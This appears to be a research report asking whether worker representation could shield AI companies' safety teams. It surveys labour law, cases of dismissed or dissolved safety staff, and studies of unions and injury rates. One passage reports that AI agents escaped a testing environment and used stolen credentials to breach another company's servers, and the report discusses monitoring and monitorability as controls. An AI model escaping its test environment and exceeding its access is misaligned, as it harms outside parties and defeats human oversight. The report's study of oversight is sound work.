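# Could worker representation protect safety and alignment teams inside AI companies?

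## What is worker representation, and which powers does it carry?

Worker representation is any arrangement in which employees choose people to speak, bargain or decide for them in dealings with their employer. Trade unions are the best-known form. Many countries have added others by law, including works councils, workplace safety representatives and employee seats on company boards. These institutions developed to deal with pay, hours, redundancies and accidents, mostly in mines, factories and offices.

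The firms that build the most capable AI models employ people to test those models for dangerous abilities, judge whether a system is safe to release, and work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals and follow the limits their developers intend. The managers who want to release a product often also hire these employees, set their budgets and can dismiss them. Employees, rather than management, choose a union or works council. Whether such a body could protect a safety team depends on what exactly needs protecting and which powers the representatives hold.

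### The internal safety function and five ways to weaken it

An internal safety function is the staff whose job is to find, measure or block hazards their organisation creates, together with their budget, access and authority. These matter as much as the staff themselves, because a salaried team that cannot get computing time to run its tests is a safety function in name only.

Writers on corporate governance have considered what such a function needs, mostly in work on internal audit. An internal audit team checks whether a company's controls work and reports directly to the board, bypassing the executives it examines. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes that auditors at AI companies examine the models, the technical systems around them, and the company's decision-making, including its release gates (points where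 a launch must wait for approval) and the controls on overriding them. It rates audits of the models as the most expensive and disruptive, because they can directly delay a release. Managers in a hurry therefore presumably have the most reason to cut back those audits.

A reporting line to the board helps, but it has limits. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) warns that senior management can capture the internal auditors. According to *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), most big technology companies already had internal auditors, but these teams often neglected the risks AI poses to society, and medium-sized research laboratories usually had none.

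The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI models, requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for checking their own risk management and to report the results to the board. They must also give that work "appropriate resources". METR, an AI evaluation organisation, repeats this requirement in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template drawn mainly from the Code. The Code also treats it as a sign of a healthy risk culture when a company does not dismiss, demote or otherwise punish people who give the authorities well-founded information about serious risks. This provision does little for employees who report a risk to the right manager and see nothing change.

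Managers can weaken a safety function in five ways:

1. They can dismiss individual members, which also warns the others.
2. They can dissolve the team and scatter its people, as OpenAI did in 2024 with its Superalignment group.
3. They can starve it of staff or computing power.
4. They can remove its access to models and documents, or its right to sign off on a release.
5. They can leave the team intact and overrule its findings, a step called management override.

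A dismissal produces a dated letter that a court can examine, but starving a team of resources may leave no evidence beyond a queue for processors. For evidence from any industry, we can ask which of the five actions management attempted, what power the workers' representatives had against it, and whether the function kept its authority afterwards. The last question matters because a union can succeed in winning good severance pay for a dismissed inspector even though the inspections still stop.

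### Who chooses the representatives, and whom they serve

| Form | Who chooses it | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Trade union | Workers who join, and who elect its officers | Its members, and everyone in the bargaining unit once the employer recognises it |
| Works council | All employees of a workplace except executives, by secret ballot | Everyone it represents there, union member or not |
| Safety representative | A recognised union (Britain) or the employees (Norway) | The employees of a defined group or area |
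| Joint safety committee | Employee representatives sit with managers whom the employer picks | The workplace as a whole, as an advisory body |
| Employee seats on the board | Employees | The company, with the employees' view in the room |

A union's power depends on recognition, which means that the employer accepts, voluntarily or by legal order, that the union may bargain for a defined group of workers, called the bargaining unit. In collective bargaining, the union and the employer negotiate terms that bind the employer for the whole unit. The unit's boundaries matter a lot to safety staff, because thirty alignment researchers among three thousand engineers would be too few to win a vote on their own.

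Works councils are strongest in Germany. *Co-determination at workplace level in Germany* (2024), by the German union federation DGB, says they exist for the benefit of everyone the establishment employs. They are not union branches. The government behind the 1972 reform first intended to make them union branches, according to JILPT, a Japanese labour research institute, but union influence over them stayed limited. Workplaces with at least five employees may elect a council, and Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*, a guide for investors, stresses that the choice lies with the staff.

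Works councils may offer little protection to the most senior safety staff at an AI company. Germany's *Works Constitution Act* (2001), in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English version, excludes executive staff. These include people who hire and fire on their own responsibility, and people with duties important to the company's development who make the relevant decisions or substantially influence them. A head of safety who signs off on model releases might well count as executive staff, and the council would then have little more than a right to be notified of that person's removal.

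*Safety reps or safety committees*, a paper from UCU, the British union for university and college staff, cites a survey in which 90% of the union's safety representatives who responded were dissatisfied with how their joint safety committee operated. The survey was already some years old, and dissatisfied people are more likely to respond, so the figure is better evidence of how representatives felt than of how well the committees worked.

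Board seats give employees less direct influence. In Germany, employee members sit on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives. Together with works councils, these seats make up codetermination, the legal right of employees to share in company decisions. The *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (2024), an English text of the German law on such seats, counts executives as employees, so a safety chief whom the works council cannot represent would still count as an employee under this law. Equal numbers of seats do not always mean equal power. *Works Constitution Act (October 11, 1952)* (1952), from German History in Documents and Images, records that the settlement of 1950 and 1951 kept full parity for coal and steel "but not beyond".

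### From a right to know to a right to strike

Representatives can have several powers, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest: information, consultation, consent, stopping work, protection from dismissal, and strike. German law introduced the weaker powers in that order. Hogan Lovells' *Works constitution in Germany* (2025), a law firm's guide, traces information and consultation rights to an Act of 1920 and the addition of codetermination rights to 1972. The stronger powers are harder to rank, because a narrow power that takes effect immediately may be worth more on a given day than a broad one that takes months.

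Information rights oblige the employer to tell worker representatives about its plans. A German employer must give the works council comprehensive information in good time, including its staffing plans, and must make available the documents the council needs. Council members must not disclose business secrets that the employer marks as confidential. So a council might learn early that a safety team is about to shrink but not be free to tell the press why that matters.

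A consultation right means that management must hear the representatives before it acts, but need not agree with them. Section 111 of the Works Constitution Act applies this right to the closure of "important departments" where the change could seriously disadvantage a large part of the staff. If talks fail, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and an independent chair can order compensation for the employees, but it cannot forbid the closure. Companies in their first four years are exempt from the compulsory compensation. A young AI company could therefore close its alignment team after consulting the representatives, and it may not have to consult them if the team is too small to count as an important department.

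Consultation rights are stronger when an employer dismisses an individual employee. Under section 102, a dismissal is void if the employer did not first consult the council. The council may oppose an ordinary dismissal on listed grounds, for instance that the employee could do another job in the company. If it objects and the employee sues, the employer must normally keep the employee at work on the same terms until the court decides. This could keep a researcher employed for a long time, but it would not restore the team's access to a model.

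Under a consent right, management may not act without the representatives' agreement or a ruling that replaces it. German works councils hold this right over working hours, devices that monitor staff, accident prevention, and some other matters. In companies with more than twenty voting employees, they also hold it over hiring and transfers. A transfer includes moving someone to a different area of work for more than a month, so if an AI company tried to empty its safety team by reassigning people to product work, each reassignment could need the council's consent. The council could refuse if the move harmed the employee and neither operational nor personal reasons justified it. The employer would then have to ask a labour court to overrule the council, and would no doubt argue operational need. The council's consent is not required for decisions about what the company makes or when it sells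 it, and the Act forbids the council to interfere in management by unilateral action.

Norway provides the clearest stop-work right, a legal power to halt dangerous work until someone has assessed the danger. Under the Labour Inspection Authority's *Section 6-3. The safety representative's right to halt dangerous work*, a representative may stop work until the Authority rules if they believe employees' lives or health are in immediate danger and see no other way to avert it. The representative is not liable for the employer's losses, and this immunity is a large part of the power because halting an operation can be expensive.

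Protection from dismissal ranks higher because the other powers depend on it. A representative who can be fired the next day will hesitate to stop anything. In Germany, an employer can summarily dismiss a works council member only with the council's consent or a court decision in its place, and no one may penalise members for holding office. These protections do not extend to the colleagues whom members represent, so an alignment researcher who won a seat on the council would gain them, but the rest of the team would not.

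The strongest power is the strike, which costs the employer money for as long as it lasts. In Germany, unions can call strikes but works councils cannot, even though works councils have the widest rights to be heard, because the Works Constitution Act forbids industrial action between a works council and an employer. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) argues that workers have this general kind of leverage in AI, where the engineers and researchers who build the systems become an important point of influence if formal regulation is weak. The paper proposes a research programme for developing tools with those workers, so its claim about their leverage has not yet been tested.

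### A worked example: Britain's safety representatives

Britain's *Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977* give a clear example of how these powers fit together. They apply wherever an employer recognises a union. If an AI company in London recognised one, the union could appoint safety representatives from among the staff. Where practicable, these would be people with two years' service at the company or two years' experience in similar work. The union would notify the company in writing of their names and the groups they represent.

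Each representative may investigate hazards and dangerous occurrences, look into colleagues' complaints, raise matters with the employer, and speak for colleagues when government inspectors visit. After giving written notice, they may inspect the workplace every three months, and sooner after a substantial change in working conditions or a notifiable accident. They get paid time off for this work and for training. These functions impose no duty on them, so a representative who misses a hazard does not take on the employer's legal responsibility for it.

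The employer must consult representatives "in good time" on several subjects. HSE's *Consulting workers on health and safety* (2012), guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, takes this to mean early enough for representatives to receive the information and respond, and for the employer to consider their response before deciding. These subjects include the health and safety consequences for employees of new workplace technologies, and the employer's arrangements for appointing its own competent safety advisers. The consultation on advisers is the closest the Regulations come to an internal safety function, and it gives workers a say, but no veto, in how the company chooses them.

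Representatives may also ask for information, subject to exceptions. One exception lets the employer withhold anything whose disclosure would cause "substantial injury" to the business for reasons other than its effect on health, safety or welfare at work. An AI company would probably claim that exception for much of its technical documentation. If two representatives ask in writing, the employer must set up a safety committee within three months. The committee makes recommendations, and HSE advises that managers should not outnumber employees on it. The guidance says that an employer who decides not to act on a representative's report should give the reasons in writing.

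A British safety representative has rights to information and consultation, plus a right of inspection. The Regulations give no right to refuse consent or halt work. They let a representative complain to a tribunal about being refused time off or pay, but not about a failure to consult. Protection from dismissal comes from separate legislation. According to HSE's website, a union's representative can also contact the regulator about a matter that could cause significant harm.

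### Harm at work and harm to the public

These powers all concern the safety of employees. The British Regulations refer to the health and safety of "the employees the safety representatives concerned represent". Norway's *Working Environment Act*, in the Labour Inspection Authority's English text, gives the representative the task of safeguarding employees' interests in the working environment. This task also covers hired staff and contractors who work closely with the firm. German works councils deal with safety at work and environmental protection in the establishment.

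AI safety teams mostly worry about harm to people outside the company. EU law defines the "systemic risk" of an advanced model by its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. If a model helps someone build a weapon, the company's employees are in no more danger than anyone else in the city. A Norwegian representative who wanted to stop the release of such a model would have to show immediate danger to employees, and would almost certainly fail.

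British law deliberately leaves public safety outside the role of workers' safety representatives. The *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* aims both to secure the safety of people at work and to protect others from the risks that work creates. Section 3 requires employers to run their business, so far as is reasonably practicable, without exposing outsiders to such risks. The representatives' functions, however, concern the workplace and the employees in it.

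The powers of worker representatives overlap partly with safety concerns. A company that lets its staff use a powerful model before release has introduced a new technology into the workplace, so representatives could ask how it affects those staff. Safety researchers are also employees, which gives representatives at least some grounds to contest their dismissal, or the dissolution or understaffing of their team, whatever the team works on. Losing access to a model, or the right to sign off on it, is harder to present as a change in working conditions. If the company overrules a researcher's finding and releases the model, that may not affect anyone's contract at all, since the researcher keeps the same job and salary.

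## How have AI companies cut, dismissed or overruled their safety staff?

Since 2020, managers at AI companies have dismissed safety and ethics staff, dissolved their teams, denied them computing power and gone ahead despite their warnings. The cases below are the best documented, and a disproportionate number involve OpenAI, partly because its current and former staff talk to journalists more often. Cutting a team's access to models without dismissing anyone is probably underreported because it is unlikely to make the news.

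| Date | Staff | What management did | Company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2020 and Feb 2021 | Two leaders of Google's Ethical AI team | Dismissed them | A resignation, then a breach of conduct and security rules |
| Oct 2022 to Mar 2023 | Microsoft's ethics and society team | Scattered most of it, then laid off the rest | Reorganisation, then job cuts |
| Apr 2024 | Two OpenAI Superalignment researchers | Dismissed them | Leaking |
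| May 2024 | OpenAI staff worried about the GPT-4o timetable | Overruled them | No corners cut |
| May 2024 | OpenAI's Superalignment team | Starved it of computing power, then dissolved it | Integration into wider research |
| Oct 2024 | OpenAI's AGI Readiness team | Dissolved it when its head left | Members moved to other teams |
| Jan 2026 | An OpenAI vice president for product policy | Dismissed her | Sex discrimination |
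| Feb 2026 | OpenAI's Mission Alignment team | Dissolved it | Routine reorganisation |
| Months before July 2026 | Two OpenAI employees worried about monitoring | Overruled them | Concerns taken seriously |
| Oct 2026 | Three OpenAI safety researchers | Dismissed them | Mishandling sensitive information |

### Cuts to save money

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in the newsletter Platformer in March 2023 that the team had about 30 members in 2020. Microsoft moved most of them elsewhere in a reorganisation in October 2022, leaving about seven. It laid off the rest the following March, during a round of 10,000 job cuts.

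Saving money explains the layoffs better than it explains the reorganisation. According to Platformer, a Microsoft vice president told the team at the time of the reorganisation that senior leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. The team had warned that Microsoft's image generator could copy the style of living artists, and had proposed blocking those artists' names in prompts. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft launched the tool without the block. Microsoft replied that it had changed the tool before launch to address the concerns.

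After the cuts, Microsoft still had a separate Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and in May 2023 the company counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. It no longer had the group that had worked alongside product designers, and the headcount doesn't show whether anyone else took over that job.

After Elon Musk bought Twitter in late 2022, he cut about half of its staff, including almost all of the team that studied bias in its algorithms. A union can bargain over who is laid off in cuts like these and on what terms, but the employer has an economic reason for them that is unrelated to the team's findings.

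### OpenAI's reorganisations

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never received anything close to that share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for processors. Some of them also said OpenAI had never made clear how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant equal amounts each year or a large amount at the end, so the team could not easily prove at any given time that the company had broken its promise.

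The team's two heads, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in the middle of that month. Leike wrote publicly that the team had been "struggling for compute", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team, saying it was integrating the members across its research. Less than two weeks later, the board set up a new safety committee, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Launches Security Committee Amid Ongoing Criticism* (2024).

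OpenAI's Superalignment team is the clearest documented case of a company depriving a safety team of resources. The departures were voluntary, and Leike soon led similar research at Anthropic, a rival AI company. But he resigned partly over resources, so his choice to leave does not rule out that management had weakened the team.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people. Its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, and OpenAI split up the team, whose remaining members moved to other teams. Brundage said he wanted to be more independent and publish more freely, and did not describe his departure as a dismissal. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI.

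In February 2026, Platformer reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which it had created in September 2024. OpenAI reassigned the team's six or seven members, made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its "chief futurist", and called the change routine for a fast-moving company. The team mainly explained the company's mission to employees and the public, so disbanding it probably harmed OpenAI's ability to find hazards much less than disbanding Superalignment did.

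OpenAI dissolved three teams in 21 months without announcing a layoff in any of them. The company says the work continued elsewhere, and for some researchers that is surely true. But dissolving a team removes a manager who can ask for processors for it, and may leave a researcher reporting to someone with a launch date to meet. Meta made a similar change in November 2023, when it split up its Responsible AI team and moved most members to its generative AI product group.

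Some staff left without any reorganisation. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. He thought people had been giving up individually. Such departures can empty a safety team as thoroughly as dismissals do, but a union or works council has no employer decision to contest.

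### Dismissals after disputes over authority

In late 2020, managers at Google told Timnit Gebru, who led the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or take Google employees' names off it. Gebru asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying. On 2 December she announced that Google had fired her, but Google said it had accepted her resignation. Its head of AI, Jeff Dean, wrote that the paper ignored relevant research and had reached the reviewers too late. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

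Google locked Mitchell out of her accounts in January 2021 and fired her in February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google treated Gebru. The Alphabet Workers Union, which had launched that January and which Google did not recognise, protested against the lockout but had no power to reverse it.

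Gebru's dispute with Google was about who decides whether researchers may publish critical findings. Google overruled her, the team's leader, and the argument that followed ended her employment. Google kept the team under a new head, Marian Croak, and said in May 2021 that it planned to double its AI ethics staff to 200. The plan suggests that Google still wanted some ethics research, although the new staff had also seen what happened to two of their predecessors.

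When OpenAI has dismissed individual employees, it has cited misconduct, while the employees have pointed to earlier disagreements. In April 2024 it fired two Superalignment researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a safety document with three outside researchers for comment, after removing sensitive material. He also said he had earlier annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI denied that the concerns he raised had led to his departure.

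In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president for product policy, in January. Her team wrote the rules for how people may use the company's products. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content, but OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. The timing is consistent with retaliation but does not prove it, and an outsider would need to see the complaint and the investigation to judge.

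### Warnings that managers set aside

Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) recounts a Washington Post investigation of OpenAI's May 2024 launch of GPT-4o. The Post found that leaders kept to the launch date despite employees' concerns about the time frame, and rushed the safety testing. An OpenAI spokesperson said, "We didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

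In a second case, which had more serious consequences, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn them about security, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Marcus's *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) reproduces the passage on the response. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible for the models to come out on time, and, according to the two employees, the company added no security measures. Months after the warning, in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

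OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes all safety concerns seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and had slowed some of its AI development. His reply appears in a Chinese summary of the investigation, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026). It does not address the charge that executives put the schedule first.

This is stronger evidence of an override than most because the Times had seen the emails. It is still unclear whether the two employees worked on a safety team, and so whether managers rejected advice from the internal safety function or from worried colleagues outside it. It is also uncertain whether better monitoring would have stopped the agents, though OpenAI has supplied some evidence that it might have helped. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that, according to a late October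 statement from OpenAI, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the incident through them. A replay is an easier test than a live incident because the engineers already know what went wrong.

### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI asked METR, an outside AI safety organisation, to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, got six days of access, which critics thought was too little. METR published its report in late August.

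On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation. Balesni had also worked on it, and was negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which mainly means that people can read a model's written-out reasoning and catch signs of misbehaviour. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

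OpenAI first said it had fired the three for mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it would not disclose specific reasons.

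The three replied on 8 October with an open letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, the bodies they regarded as responsible for overseeing safety. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, answer several allegations:

- They deny being the source of an article in The Information about new OpenAI models that might be harder to monitor. They argue that the leak damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits.
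- Korbak, they write, tried to follow OpenAI's policies on outside contact as they stood during an investigation without precedent.
- Balesni kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Board members and senior executives knew of his work with other companies.
- Wang had access to an executive's email because OpenAI had given it to her for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
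- They had heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but nobody at OpenAI had put it to them, so they had no chance to respond.

According to Korbak, OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and a guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said he was told orally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said that OpenAI gave the email access as its reason. Balesni believed that the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

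The next day, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), a blog post summarising TechCrunch and CNBC reporting, adds that an internal memo from a research leader praised the three and denied retaliation. A spokesperson also told TechCrunch that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator.

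More details of OpenAI's case came out later in the month. According to Constantin, the company had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert, and that the firings followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. A company in that position has reason to worry about secrets. But disappearing messages are common among people who discuss security, and they don't show whether anyone sent confidential material.

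Much of the dispute is about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were. The three write that "internal policies were being developed in real time" and ask the company to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They may have followed their team's usual practices and still broken a written policy. OpenAI may also have enforced a rule against them that it had let others ignore. Settling this would require the policies, the messages and records of how OpenAI treated comparable employees, none of which the company has published.

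The letter contains three requests: that OpenAI keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company, that it preserve the monitorability of its most advanced models, and that it protect open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. The memo's author agreed with all three, so the company and the researchers it fired do not openly disagree about what a safety function needs. The researchers fear that their dismissal will frighten colleagues and give OpenAI a pretext to restrict METR's access. OpenAI would then have weakened the safety function by much more than the loss of three people.

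Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI about the case on 29 October. They asked the company, by 13 November, to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to explain what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. It is doubtful that the three legally count as whistleblowers, since a lawyer quoted by Nolan thinks California's protections do not cover disclosures to private outsiders.

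### New oversight and new hiring

OpenAI has also strengthened parts of its safety function. When OpenAI (2024) announced the board's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member, so the person in charge of launches helped to oversee their safety. That September, OpenAI made it an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). The committee can delay a release until the company deals with a safety concern. On paper, this is a stronger power than the Superalignment team had, but it belongs to directors rather than to the researchers who find hazards.

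AI companies have also continued to hire safety staff. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised a $555,000 salary for a head of preparedness to lead testing of its models for catastrophic risks, and within weeks it hired someone from Anthropic. Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment group reported in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. Companies that only wanted to get rid of safety work would not spend money this way.

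The Hugging Face incident also led OpenAI to pause training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the House Democrats' letter. The lawmakers want the pause to last until independent oversight is in place, because OpenAI's management can currently end it whenever it chooses.

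## Do safety representatives, unions and works councils make a measurable difference?

Economists have compared injuries, deaths, inspections and investment in workplaces with and without worker representatives. None of these studies tracks whether management later cut a company's safety department, so they don't directly estimate how well a union or works council would protect one. They do test some of the conditions that protection would depend on, such as whether representatives make work safer, whether they bring in outside inspectors, and whether managers make different decisions when employees have a formal voice.

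### Why a safer workplace can report more injuries

Unions train their members to spot hazards and press managers to remove them. Yet most statistical studies of the period since 1970 did not find fewer injuries in unionised workplaces, and several found more. Morantz (2013), in *Coal Mine Safety*, reviews these studies and suspects that problems with the injury records explain much of this result.

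Suppose two factories employ 1,000 people each. The first has no union and 40 injuries a year, but its workers report only half of them because they fear for their jobs. The second has a union and 30 injuries a year, and its workers report nine in ten. The official record shows 20 injuries at the first factory and 27 at the second, so the safer factory looks more dangerous. Morantz cites two studies consistent with this reporting gap, in which union members were more likely to receive compensation than other workers who described similar rates of injury. Judging AI companies by the number of safety incidents their staff report would create the same problem, because a company with a well-protected safety team would probably report more.

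Selection is another problem, because people in dangerous jobs have more reason to form a union. A simple comparison therefore sets risky unionised workplaces against safer ones without a union. Litwin's *Trade Unions and Industrial Injury in Great Britain* (2000) found that unions gravitated to accident-prone workplaces and then reduced injuries there. Selection could also work the other way if the employers who spend least on safety are the best at defeating unions. Morantz thinks this plausible but knows of no research that confirms it.

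Unions may also have no effect on safety, or a harmful one. Li, Rohlin and Singleton (2017), in *Labor Unions and Occupational Safety*, note that a union might accept more danger for higher wages, or that an employer facing a higher wage bill might spend less on safety. To measure the effect, a researcher needs injury figures that are hard to hide, and must compare unionised and non-unionised workplaces that were about equally dangerous to begin with.

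### A British estimate that shrank

The best-known British figure comes from *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (Reilly, Paci and Holl, 1995). The paper analysed 432 private factories, using a 1990 national survey that recorded each workplace's injuries and how it managed safety. It estimated 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees where managers handled safety alone, and 5.7 fewer where there was a safety committee and unions chose all of its employee members.

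British safety authorities cited the study as showing that union safety representatives and joint committees were associated with "over 50% fewer injuries", and *The Union Effect*, from Britain's union federation, the TUC, repeats the claim. The original results were more mixed. Committees on which unions chose nobody had 4.9 fewer injuries per 1,000, close to the figure for all-union committees. Committees that mixed union-chosen and other members had 3.4 fewer, a difference that could have been due to chance.

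Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, could not reproduce the analysis using the same survey. In their version, factories where managers decided alone had 5.1 injuries per 1,000 and those with all-union committees had 4.5, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. They attribute the failure to the model, which used 42 variables for 432 factories and left only a handful of factories in some categories. Small differences in how they classified the factories changed the result.

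They then simplified the model and compared factories that had any joint arrangement with factories that had none. The 1990 data gave 2.9 injuries per 1,000 for factories with a joint arrangement and 3.4 for those without, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The next survey, from 1998, used a broader definition of injury and provided 288 usable factories. In that survey, joint arrangements were associated with 0.7 fewer injuries per 1,000, against a base of 16.3, but this difference could also have been due to chance.

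One further test did find a large effect, but its model can't be relied on for the size of that effect. In 1990 only unionised workplaces had a legal right to demand a safety committee, so unions, committees and danger were hard to separate. When Nichols and his co-authors adjusted the 1998 data for this, the model predicted 26 injuries per 1,000 with joint arrangements and 36 without, both far above the survey's average of about 16 for all manufacturing. Nichols and his co-authors concluded only that employers should not leave safety to management alone.

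Other analyses of the 1998 survey disagree with each other. Nichols and colleagues report that Fenn and Ashby found more reported injuries and illnesses where unions and joint committees were present. Nichols and colleagues also criticise Litwin's study for using only a fraction of the available cases. A later British study, by Robinson and Smallman, was more favourable. *Cooperation or resistance* quotes their 2013 conclusion that representative participation goes with lower levels of injury, and that "some participation is better than none". That is still a correlation, and managers who already care about safety may be more willing to let workers participate.

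### American coal mines

Coal mining offers better evidence because deaths in mines are hard to conceal. Morantz studied 2,645 underground mines in the United States between 1993 and 2010, using federal injury reports and Energy Department records of which mines had a union. She compared mines, controlling for size, age, productivity, region, extraction method and past safety record. For part of the period, she also had confidential data on geology and ownership.

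She sorted injuries by how easily they might go unreported. "Traumatic" injuries are those with visible effects, such as fractures, amputations and burns. The rest include strains and other conditions that build up over time, and it is easier to dispute whether work caused them.

| Outcome | Unionised mines compared with others, public data, 1993–2010 | With confidential data, 1998–2010 |
|---|---|---|
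| Deaths | 65% fewer | 58% fewer |
| Traumatic injuries | 24% fewer | 31% fewer |
| All injuries | 15% more | No clear difference |
| Non-traumatic injuries | 35% more | 26% more |

Better reporting at unionised mines would move the gap in this direction. A researcher who looked only at total injuries would have concluded that unions had no effect or made mines more dangerous.

The estimated reduction in deaths is imprecise, with a plausible range of 29% to 83%. The mines recorded 353 underground deaths over the 18 years, 75 of them at unionised mines. For traumatic injuries, the range is 14% to 32%. The reduction in these injuries was about 30% in the largest quarter of mines, while the smallest half showed no reliable reduction. The reduction was slight before 1999 and roughly a third afterwards.

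Only about 6% of the mines gained or lost a union during the period, mostly around economic shocks, so Morantz could not usefully compare the same mine before and after. Unionised miners were also older, with a median age of 51 in 2010 compared with about 45 for non-union miners, and she had no data on age or experience at each mine. But if dangerous mines were more likely to unionise, her method would underestimate how much unions improved safety. Overall, the study is fairly good evidence that unions made large mines safer.

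The United Mine Workers of America had unusual powers. Its health and safety committees at individual mines carried out their own inspections and accompanied federal inspectors. Under the union's agreement with the coal operators' association, a committee could close a hazardous section in extreme cases. The union also employed safety staff in Washington and in the regions. In effect, it had built a second safety function outside management's control, which could keep working if a mine operator cut its own. A newly recognised union at an AI company would have nothing comparable, and would need people who understood model testing before it could build a safety function of its own.

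### What happens after a close union vote

American union elections allow a more careful comparison. A union gains the right to bargain if it wins a majority, so a workplace where it won 51% of the vote gets a union and one where it won 49% does not. The two should otherwise be similar, including in how dangerous they are. Comparing workplaces just above and just below the threshold, known as a regression discontinuity design, deals with selection better than adjusting for known differences can.

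In *Effects of Union Certification on Workplace-Safety Enforcement*, Sojourner and Yang matched union certification elections from 1985 to 2009 with records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. They estimated the effects of certification from the close elections in their sample of 31,052 workplaces.

A union victory led to about 7 more inspections a year per 1,000 workplaces, on top of a sample average of about 30. All of the increase came from inspections that began with a complaint, and inspections that OSHA schedules by its own criteria did not rise, as one would expect if the union caused the change. When an inspection took place, a union representative was about 27 percentage points more likely to accompany the inspector, although the researchers scaled up their estimate to get this figure because most workplaces had no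 inspection.

Inspectors also cited about 2.2 more violations a year for every 100 workplaces. Penalties rose by about $139 a year per workplace, though this result is less certain. The share of inspections that found any violation stayed the same, so the additional complaints were not noticeably weaker than the old ones.

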